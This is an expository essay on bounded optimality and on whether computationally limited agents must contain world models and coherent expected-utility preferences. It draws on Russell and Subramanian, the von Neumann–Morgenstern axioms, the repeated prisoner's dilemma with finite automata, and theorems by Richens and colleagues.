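# World models and coherent preferences in agents that are optimal under limited computation

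## The question and the concepts it rests on

Some theorems in decision theory and the theory of artificial agents show that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must carry a model of its environment. Others show that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome. These theorems concern agents that do the best possible thing, or nearly the best, however long it takes to work out. Animals, people and computer programs all have to act before they could finish such a calculation. It is less settled whether the best agent that a limited machine can run must also have a model of its environment and consistent preferences.

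Suppose a chess program runs on an ordinary laptop with a fixed amount of memory, has one second per move, and plays against a known population of opponents. Suppose also that no other program the laptop could run would win more points on average. What must this program contain? It could search by working out where each legal move leads and what the opponent might reply, then picking the line that ends best. It could store a move for each position it is likely to meet. Or it could apply quick rules, such as capturing any undefended piece, and never look ahead. Real chess programs mix these methods, and we can't tell which mixture a program uses just from knowing that it is the best for its machine.

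### Agents, environments and scores

An environment has states, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent observes. In tournament chess, the state includes the clocks as well as the board. The agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses this definition of a policy and extends it to goal-conditioned policies, which also take a goal as input. Two programs with entirely different internal workings have the same policy if they respond identically to every history.

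Each run earns a score. If the agent might face any of several environments E, with probabilities p(E), the expected score of a policy π is the weighted sum

V(π) = Σ p(E) · V(π, E),

which is the measure that Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), apply to agents with limited computing power. The scoring function belongs to whoever sets the task. Russell and Subramanian note that the agent itself need not represent it, and a chess program can indeed collect tournament points without a line of code about points.

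The unbounded optimum is the policy with the highest expected score among all policies, ignoring the cost of computing it. The bounded optimum is the program with the highest expected score among those a given machine can run in time. Regret is the shortfall of a policy's score from the best possible score, so it depends on which optimum sets the standard. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, measure regret as a fraction of the unbounded optimum's probability of success. An agent with failure rate δ reaches each goal with at least 1 − δ times that probability. If the unbounded optimum succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. They call such an agent "bounded", which can be confusing because the definition limits its failures but not its time or memory.

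A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment. Richens and colleagues define it as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A chess program that represents the current board perfectly but has no information about how the pieces move has no world model in this sense. Planning means choosing an action at run time by predicting the outcomes of alternatives and comparing them.

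A stored policy retrieves or directly computes an action without predicting or comparing anything. The extreme case is a lookup table, which *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* defines as storing a representation of every input alongside its output and searching the list for a match. Heuristics are rules that take little computation and exploit some regularity in the environments where they run. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops, where an agent that follows the left-hand wall always gets out without needing a map. In practice, the categories overlap. To square the last digit of a number, a program might compute the last digit and then look up its square in a table of ten rows. This program can handle numbers of any length, which no finite table of whole numbers could do.

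Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent agents can do without models. According to Richens and colleagues, he held that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, with no explicit representation.

### The expected-utility axioms

An agent has coherent preferences if its choices fit the maximisation of the expected value of one utility function. The standard conditions for this concern lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four:

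- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains true after one mixes each of them with the same chance of any third lottery C.

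John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that links these conditions to utility. It applies to a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that includes every mixture of its members. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, Σ p · u(outcome). The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. If a chess player finds a guaranteed draw exactly as good as an even chance of a win or a loss, then setting u(loss) = 0 and u(win) = 1 makes u(draw) = ½. On the same scale, a more cautious player who would accept the gamble only if the chance of winning were at least ¾ has u(draw) = ¾.

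The theorem has content because some patterns of choice fit no utility function at all. An agent that violates transitivity may swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C back for A, ending with what it had minus the payment. Breaches of independence are subtler. The economist Maurice Allais described one in the 1950s, which the encyclopedia presents with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400, when the remaining tickets pay nothing. The first preference requires

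0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0),

and the second requires the reverse. No assignment of utilities satisfies both, though philosophers disagree about whether such people are being irrational.

How demanding the axioms are depends on what counts as a preference. If preferences are judgements, completeness is doubtful, since an agent may have no view about how two very different options compare. If they are dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the agent always does something. For a program known only by its choices, the substantive requirements therefore come mostly from the other axioms. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 version starts from preferences among acts with uncertain results and derives both a probability function and a utility function, so it treats beliefs, too, as patterns in the agent's choices.

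### Why the conclusions do not carry over automatically

A given machine can run only some policies, and the unbounded optimum is often not among them. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that searches the game to its end. The search would find the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, so the program loses on time without moving. If a machine cannot run the unbounded optimum, a theorem about that policy alone implies nothing about the best policy the machine can run.

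Even if the best program with unlimited time has a certain property, the best program under a time limit may or may not have it. In a made-up example, program X averages 100 points, has the property, and needs an hour per move. Program Y averages 90, lacks the property, and needs half a second. Program Z averages 85, has the property, and needs a full second. With unlimited time, the best program is X, which has the property, but with one second per move it is Y, which lacks it. If Y and Z swapped scores, the best one-second program would have the property, and the theorem about unlimited time is true in either case.

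Theorems about near-optimal agents apply more widely. Many are selection theorems, which show that any agent that performs well enough on some range of tasks must have a certain property. If every policy that scores within 5% of the unbounded optimum must have the property, then so must any program that averages 95 points or more, whatever machine it runs on. Program Y is exempt only because its score is too low. The result of Richens and colleagues has this form. Whether such a result applies to programs on a limited machine depends on how close they can get to the unbounded optimum.

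The bounded optimum is by definition the solution to a maximisation problem, but the maximisation runs over whole programs, so the winning program's separate choices need not maximise the expectation of anything. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* makes a similar point about selection by expected utility: plenty of policies might violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still tend to push the environment towards states that the utility function ranks highly. The entry *standard agent* on the forum LessWrong grants that bounded agents cannot evaluate every action and so cannot reach a true maximum of expected utility except in very simple cases, but refers readers to an argument that "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent". To apply to advanced AI, that argument needs a premise about what optimisation produces when computation is scarce.

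### Behaviour, information and structure

Three kinds of conclusion from these theorems could carry over to a limited agent. The first is that its behaviour follows a pattern, with choices that fit some rule such as maximising one utility function. The second is that an observer could recover information from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this type by giving an agent either-or goals. The agent's choice shows which of the two it is more likely to achieve, and from enough of these choices they can estimate the environment's transition probabilities. The third is that the agent's program contains a particular structure. The working hypothesis in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is that an agent-like structure has a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that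 selects among those results.

An observer may learn very little from the fact that an agent's behaviour is coherent. Richens and colleagues observe that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. The easiest way is to pick a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Every action then maximises expected utility, including random ones, so an observer learns nothing about the environment from watching the agent.

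Pattern and information together also don't guarantee structure. A lookup table can have both without it. We can build such a table by running a planning program in advance on every history that could arise within some number of steps, for every goal up to some length, recording the action it takes each time, and then deleting the planner. Over that range the table and the planner have the same policy, so if the planner's choices fit a utility function, the table's do too. If an observer can recover transition probabilities by querying the planner, the same queries to the table yield the same probabilities, because the recovery procedure uses only the policy as input. By the definition given earlier, the table even contains a world model, since its rows jointly hold the information. But when the table is used to choose an action, it only looks up a stored entry, without predicting or comparing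 anything.

Something close to this exists. Programmers have built chess endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate, and the tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces. An engine that consults one plays those positions perfectly with hardly any search.

The theorems leave room for the table. Richens and colleagues state that their result proves the policy encodes a world model, but does not prove that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the expected-utility principle likewise specifies which acts an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, without specifying the internal process. The chess question was about what the laptop holds and does during its one second. Perhaps nobody could fill in such a table without first running something like an agent, but then the planning would have happened before that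 second.

The table's main weakness is its size. It needs a row for every sequence of observations, so with ten possible observations at each step, twenty steps produce 10<sup>20</sup> sequences. Compression helps only up to a point. The bound in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* implies that a table with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, all different from one another, takes at least 2n · log₂(2n) bits however its entries are encoded. A 10,000-bit program that answers correctly on 510 such inputs therefore cannot be a lookup table, though for a handful of inputs the table may be the shorter program. A program that is not a table need not plan or have a separate model to plan with. The wall-following rule, for example, does neither. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* conjectures that agent-like structure increases as runs lengthen, required performance rises and permitted program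 length shrinks. It gives no proof and says a disproof would be equally exciting.

A tight enough limit on time and memory rules out both the ideal planner and the giant table, and people disagree about what replaces them. On one view, heuristics and stored answers are the best use of scarce computation, because predicting and comparing outcomes takes longer than applying a quick rule. The best limited agent may then consult no world model, and its choices may not fit any single utility function.

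The opposing view is that limited computation makes models and goals more necessary, because an agent that cannot store an answer for every situation has to compress what it needs. Together, a compact model and a compact goal can generate suitable actions in far more situations than the agent could list.

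## Bounded optimality as the choice of the best feasible program

Both views make claims about the best agent that a limited machine can run, and nobody can test those claims without an exact definition of that phrase. Russell and Subramanian gave one, which they called bounded optimality. They wanted a goal for AI research that real programs could meet, and they left open whether the best program would plan, reason or merely react.

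### From policies to programs

A policy, which Russell and Subramanian call an agent function, has no running time. To account for running time, they add an architecture M, an interpreter that can run a finite set L<sub>M</sub> of programs. At each time step, M takes the program, its internal state and the latest observation, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the action may be to do nothing. Running program *l* on M produces a policy, written Agent(*l*, M). The same program will often produce a different policy on a slower machine, because its answers arrive after the environment has changed.

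The policies that a machine can produce form the set

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(*l*, M) for some program *l* in L<sub>M</sub> }.

This set is much smaller than the set of computable policies. A policy is computable if some program eventually returns the right action, and feasible only if a program on M returns it in time. We can now write the two optima side by side, with V as the expected score:

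f<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(f), over all policies f;

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(Agent(*l*, M)), over the programs *l* in L<sub>M</sub>.

The unbounded optimum f<sub>opt</sub> does not depend on the machine, so it may not lie in Feasible(M). The bounded optimum l<sub>opt</sub> always exists. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of tied programs, does better than the rest. However, proving that a best program exists doesn't identify it. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, which can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> programs. At least one of these has the best expected result under tournament rules, but they admit that they can't say which.

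### Why the choice is among programs

Russell and Subramanian arrived at this definition by rejecting three others. One of these, perfect rationality, requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. AIXI is a pure case. This theoretical agent considers every computable environment and gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Its ideal policy maximises expected reward over this mixture and, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, does not account for the agent's own computation.

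Calculative rationality requires only that the program eventually return the action that would have been right when it started. A chess program that searches to the end of the game meets this standard even if it loses on time. The weakness, as *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes it, is that calculative rationality sets requirements for computability but none for complexity.

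Metalevel rationality tries to fix this by accounting for the time and effort that thinking takes. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good. In 1952 Good observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so real agents have an interest in keeping both down. By 1971 he was distinguishing ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which maximises expected utility minus a penalty for the time and effort of deliberating. In chess with a time limit per move, a type II player would examine the lines that lead to the best move, out of all those it could examine in time.

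But finding the right lines to examine is also a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. If the agent must also optimise that computation, it faces another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Savage described a similar problem in a 1967 draft, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To comply fully with expected-utility theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

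Simon's own proposal, satisficing, was more practical. The agent looks through its options only until it finds one that reaches a preset aspiration level. This avoids the regress, and Simon could work out the best aspiration level for certain problems. Russell and Subramanian object that the rest of the agent's design stays fixed, so the method can't show whether a quite different program would do better.

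Bounded optimality removes the regress by moving the optimisation outside the agent. The program only has to belong to the feasible set and score at least as well, on average, as every other program in that set, so its individual computations need no separate justification while it runs. Russell even argues that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense", only a best configuration to have when it must make a decision.

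A bounded-optimal chess program may overlook a win that a slightly longer search would have found, even in a position where it had time to search longer. A rule for recognising such positions would take instructions and memory, and this might lose the program more points elsewhere than the rule would gain. A poor individual choice therefore doesn't show that the program is suboptimal, which matters for the theorems about utility.

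### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove what the bounded optimum is for a deliberately simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward of the action it recommends. A program is a sequence of these procedures. At the deadline, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

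An agent might have three procedures available: r₁ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r₂ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r₃ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 4 seconds, only r₁ can finish, so the best score is 0.2. With 6 seconds r₂ is best, and with 8 seconds r₃ is. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting *c* times its running time. All three procedures yield 0.1 units of quality per second, so r₃ is best whenever *c* is below 0.1, and none of them is worth running when *c* is above 0.1.

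An uncertain deadline makes lists useful. Suppose that it is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, that a signal announces it when it comes, and that the program runs r₁, r₂ and r₃ in order. For the first 2 seconds the machine has no answer. From 2 to 7 seconds it has the answer from r₁, and after 7 seconds the answer from r₂. Procedure r₃ would finish only at 14 seconds, so it contributes nothing. The expected score is

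0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

No other list does better. Running r₃ alone gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline usually comes first. Running r₂ alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which ties with the full list, and so does running r₁ followed by r₂. The tied programs have different contents and policies, so someone who knew exactly the machine, the task and the best possible score still could not tell which of them the machine was running.

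Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a more realistic device, a simulated mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 networks, with slower ones more accurate, and a procedure that instantly sends a letter to the reject bin. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less regular. They concluded that a bounded agent facing unexpected demands should probably have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated.

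The sorter also shows what it means for the utility function to belong to the designer. The designers gave a correctly sorted letter a value of 1, a misdirected one 0, and a rejected one a separate value. They used these values to choose the networks in the sequence. The finished program doesn't need them, because its networks run in order of increasing quality and it can just keep the latest answer.

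This agent is provably optimal although it neither plans nor represents its goal, but it is only weak evidence that heuristics are enough. Each letter is a separate episode, and where one letter goes has no effect on the next, so looking ahead would not help. The proof also covers only lists of procedures drawn from a given set, and does not show what a good procedure contains.

### Allowing a faster machine

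Exact bounded optimality is fragile. A slightly faster processor can change which program wins, as the change from 6 to 8 seconds did above. Computer scientists deal with the same problem in the study of algorithms by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian borrow the idea. Let V\*(*l*, M, n) be the lowest score that program *l* gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster, or given k times the memory. Program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

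V\*(*l*, kM, n) ≥ V\*(*l′*, M, n)

for every program *l′* and every n above n₀. In words, the program needs only a machine some fixed factor better in order to match any rival in all sufficiently complex environments. An algorithm that is optimal in the ordinary sense of complexity theory is a special case.

A looser version uses the average score and drops the condition on complexity. A program far too slow for the original machine can pass this version if the constant k is large. Program X from the earlier made-up example needed an hour per move when the limit was one second. On a machine 3,600 times as fast, it meets the limit and scores 100, which beats everything the original machine can run. So X passes the averaged test with k = 3,600, and it has the property that the one-second optimum, program Y, lacks. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program of this kind unless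 k were enormous. The worst-case version is harder to pass. If a program's running time doubles with each step in complexity while a rival's grows slowly, the program fails for every fixed k.

The slack makes it possible to build universal programs, which are asymptotically bounded-optimal whatever the time pressure turns out to be. A universal program runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. With the three procedures above and a unit of one second, the sequence is nothing, r₁, r₁ again, then r₃.

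Repeating work like this wastes only a limited amount of time. If the deadline turns out to be *t*, one of the doubling budgets lies between *t* and 2*t*, and all the budgets up to and including it add up to less than 4*t*. A machine four times as fast therefore completes them all before the deadline, including a program designed for at least time *t*. In the example, the faster machine finishes r₃ after 2.75 seconds and has an expected score of about 0.55 under the uniform deadline, against 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of that gain comes from the extra speed, since a program made for the faster machine and this deadline would score about 0.58. Not knowing the deadline in advance therefore requires the faster machine and lowers the expected score by about 0.03.

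A universal program must also have a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops then. If the value of acting instead falls steadily with delay, there is no signal, and someone has to give the program a target quality at which to act. This target plays the same role as Simon's aspiration level.

### The cost of finding the program

The definition of bounded optimality accounts for running time, because late answers score badly, and for memory, because L<sub>M</sub> contains only programs that fit, but not for the work of finding l<sub>opt</sub>. That work can be considerable even for the simple machine. With 40 procedures, there are 2<sup>40</sup> lists to consider, about a trillion, even after applying the rule that some best list always runs from low quality to high. Russell and Subramanian give a method that builds the best list piece by piece in a number of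 steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is the sum of their running times. For the sorter's 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40, n²L is about 1.3 million. But a theorem by John Binder shows that if a method can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at individual times, the number of queries must grow exponentially in the worst case.

Finding the best program is harder for richer machines. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, argues that bounded optimality is the best of the four standards it considers, but accepts that it is difficult to achieve in practice and perhaps impossible in some cases. The agent's designer also has limits, and may not find l<sub>opt</sub>.

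Someone also has to learn the qualities of the procedures from experience, and Russell and Subramanian prove that this can work for their simple machine. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with its running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε<sub>q</sub> of the truth, the resulting program scores within ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub> of the bounded optimum. For suitable classes of procedure, the number of training episodes required grows only polynomially as these tolerances shrink. The guarantee weakens with fewer episodes, no matter how fast the machine is.

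So "limited computation" can refer to at least four different shortages:

- Run time, the computation available for each decision. If it is short and memory is plentiful, it pays to store answers worked out beforehand, a strategy called amortised optimisation.
- Memory, for the program itself and for what it keeps track of. If it is short and time is plentiful, a brief program can recompute what a longer one would have stored.
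- Training computation, the work spent looking for a program. The ideal program may fit the machine comfortably and still be one that no affordable search would find.
- Data. Many programs may fit the available experience equally well, and the search then has no grounds for picking out the one that would score highest in future.

A claim about the best limited agent can be true under one of these shortages and false under another. For example, the giant table from the previous section suits a machine with plenty of memory and little time to compute, but it is much less attractive if the work of filling it in also counts.

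Some recent work does count the computation used to search for a program. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models how people try to work out the rule behind a sequence. It limits memory by giving each candidate program a code length, and limits computation separately by having the learner find programs through a random search with finite resources. The score is the average error of the programs the search finds, so a short, accurate program doesn't help a learner who never finds it.

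Russell and Subramanian keep the learning algorithm outside the agent. If the agent learns while it acts, learning uses some of its own run time, so the definition of bounded optimality covers learning too. They warn that there may then be no stable best configuration, because a program too small for its environment will have to plan for the short term and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

A limit on computation can also be a penalty. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science in which the agent's utility function includes a penalty for thinking as well as the results of its actions. The fixed penalty per second in the example above is of this kind, whereas a memory of eight megabytes is a cap.

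### A conclusion that limited players escape

The example of program Y used invented numbers to show that the best limited program can lack a property of the unbounded optimum. Game theorists have proved that this can happen in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. They play N rounds, and both know N. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

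In every equilibrium between unbounded players, both defect in every round. In the last round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, and there is no later round in which the other can punish it. Since both players therefore defect in the last round, the same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

Now suppose that each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) shows, in the simplest version of the result, that cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both automata may have k states, with k at least 2 and less than N. The equilibrium strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first, then copies the opponent's previous move, and needs two states. With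 the payoffs above, the only way to gain against it is to cooperate for N − 1 rounds and defect in the last, which an automaton with fewer than N states cannot do. It would have to repeat a state while cooperating, and would then go round the same loop for as long as the opponent cooperated, never defecting.

If the opponent is fixed and plays tit-for-tat, this result also applies to a single agent in a fixed environment. Over 100 rounds, the unbounded optimum scores 301 points and defects at the end, while the best automaton with fewer than 100 states scores 300 and never defects. The automaton's score is only a third of one per cent lower, so a selection theorem that tolerates a larger shortfall than that cannot imply that an agent defects at the end.

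Cooperation can survive even when the automata are large enough to count the rounds. Abraham Neyman announced the theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), and his *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the exact condition. For every positive integer k there is a T₀ such that, if the game has T ≥ T₀ rounds and both automata have between T<sup>1/k</sup> and T<sup>k</sup> states, some equilibrium in randomised strategies gives payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the permitted sizes run from 100 states to 100 million, provided that T₀ is at most 10,000.

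Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis made this result more precise in 1994. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives their thresholds for a game of n rounds in which mutual cooperation pays 3. If at least one player's machine has fewer than 2<sup>cn</sup> states, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), then for large enough n there is an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε per round. If both machines have at least 2<sup>n−1</sup> states, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. The result for unbounded players therefore holds only when both machines are exponentially large in the length of the game.

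The proof works by using up the players' spare memory. In the outline in *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, each player opens with a random string of moves, a "business card" that the other must memorise. After some rounds to even out the scores, they repeatedly cooperate for a while and then play back a combination of the two cards to prove they still remember them. Any mistake brings permanent defection. A player who used states to count rounds would have too few left to remember the cards. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such patterns are fragile, because the machine needs all its capacity to follow them and a little noise makes them collapse.

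These theorems are about games, and they establish less about single agents. They show that cooperative equilibria exist, but limited players may still defect in every round, since constant defection remains a best reply to itself. A limit helps a player here only by changing how the opponent plays, although limiting one of the two can be enough, as in the first threshold that Halpern gives. An agent alone in a fixed environment never gains by having fewer programs to choose from. The limits can change how the players behave, but they don't make the players incoherent, since Neyman stresses that each automaton still strictly maximises its utility among the strategies allowed to it.

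Penalizing each state, instead of capping the number of states, can make cooperation harder to sustain. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, study the game with infinitely many rounds, where unbounded players can already sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection. They subtract a fixed amount from each player's payoff for every state in its program. If both players cooperate unless provoked, neither ever uses the state that carries out the punishment, so each can raise its payoff by deleting that state, which removes the threat.

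Cooperation can then survive only if the players use their defecting states. In Muhammad and Joseph's solution, both machines defect for a set number of rounds at the start, as a password, and then cooperate. Any deviation sends them back to the beginning. With the payoffs used here, their formula implies that this works up to a penalty of half a point per state per round, and that above it no equilibrium leads to lasting cooperation. If the players may also swap machines during the game, any penalty at all rules out lasting cooperation, because once the password is over, each player would do better by discarding the states that produced it.

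## What the internal-model theorems prove about agents with limited computation

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator holds a system steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does for a room. If the title were literally true, it would cover machines with limited computation too, since any program that regulated a system well, on any hardware, would have to be a model of it.

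Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than its title. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows that under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model in which each action stands for the states that lead to it. But the policy may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a heater has a built-in thermostat that keeps any room at 20 degrees as long as the heater is on. A regulator that always leaves the heater on then controls the temperature perfectly but contains no information about the room.

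More recent theorems require the agent to do well on so many different tasks that no constant policy could do well on all of them. Their proofs recover facts about the environment from the agent's choices.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and must still make it well after someone alters the environment. The environment is a set of variables that influence one another probabilistically. An alteration sets a variable to some value or transforms its value in a fixed way, and random mixtures of alterations also count. The agent knows which alteration was made but cannot retrain.

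Suppose an agent that can't see the sky must decide whether to carry an umbrella. It scores 1 point if the decision suits the weather and 0 if not. Someone tells it that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If it naturally rains with probability p, the total chance of rain is q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent takes the umbrella once this passes 0.5. An observer who doesn't know p can raise q from 0 and see when the agent switches to taking the umbrella. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

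The observer can use the same method to find causes, by forcing cloud cover, repeating the procedure, and working out the resulting chance of rain. An agent that knows only that clouds and rain go together can't reliably get these decisions right, because the correlation doesn't determine whether clouds cause rain or rain causes clouds.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study. The optimal decisions under all mixtures of alterations determine the causal links and probabilities of every variable that affects the agent's utility, even those the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the results but never their average. If the agent has some regret, weak causal links may be missing and the recovered probabilities contain errors, which grow in proportion to the regret when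 it is small. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, which is true of the umbrella example but not of chess. They expect the result to extend further, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to identify an optimal policy after any such alteration. This result doesn't account for the computation needed to find that policy. The rules of chess are a perfect model of how the pieces move, but a laptop can't reliably use them to find the best move in one second. A limited agent may therefore have all the information the theorem requires and still have high regret.

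### Bets on how often a transition happens

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each of its goals is a sequence of subgoals, or several acceptable sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent must have a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to some depth.

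Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability p on each push. The robot can achieve its goal either by pressing a green button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a red button and then having it open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, and it can always come back for another push, so the only choice that matters is which button it presses first. If p = 0.3, the chances of success with each button are as follows.

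| k | At most k openings (green) | More than k openings (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green at k = 3, the median number of openings. This is the smallest k for which "at most k" is at least as likely as not. The median of such a count is always within 1 of the average, which is 10p, so an observer can estimate p by dividing the switching point by the number of pushes. Here the estimate is 3/10, with an error of at most 1/10. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the error is at most 1/100.

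For each k, the observer sets the goal, notes which button the robot presses, and can then end the run without watching the door. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state yields the full set of transition probabilities, which is a world model by the definition used here.

An imperfect robot blurs the switching point. If δ = 0.5, the robot may press the worse button whenever that button's chance is at least half of the other's. This holds at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 1 or k = 4, so the switch may come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate may be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. For N pushes, which correspond to a depth of 2N + 1, the general bound is

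|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

Longer goals can make up for poor performance. With δ = 0.9, the robot's chance of success may be as much as 90% below the best possible, yet 840 pushes are still enough to estimate a probability of 0.3 to within 0.05. But the guarantee has to hold for every goal in the set. If the robot is certain to fail even one achievable goal, then δ = 1 and the bound is infinite.

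The recovered model omits some of what Richens and Everitt recover. It may show that clouds and rain tend to appear together after some action, but not which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

A myopic agent pursues only goals that its next action either achieves or fails to achieve. To be optimal, it needs to know which action has the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. If pushing opens the door with probability 0.9 and pulling with probability 0.6, the agent pushes. It also pushes if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

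Richens and colleagues prove this. Any choices an optimal myopic agent makes would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have identical effects. In such an environment, a given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1, so the agent's choices don't constrain that probability. One-step goals only compare actions with each other, while the goals about ten pushes compare the number of times a transition occurs with k, which the observer can raise or lower.

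The mail sorter in the previous section faces only one-step tasks, so the theorem implies nothing about its contents, however well it sorts.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see the state they are in. A robot that picks its button by tossing a fair coin succeeds half the time for every k. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so the robot's failure rate is at most ½, even though its choices carry no information about the door. The theorem for agents that choose at random therefore has a stricter performance requirement, that δ be below ½.

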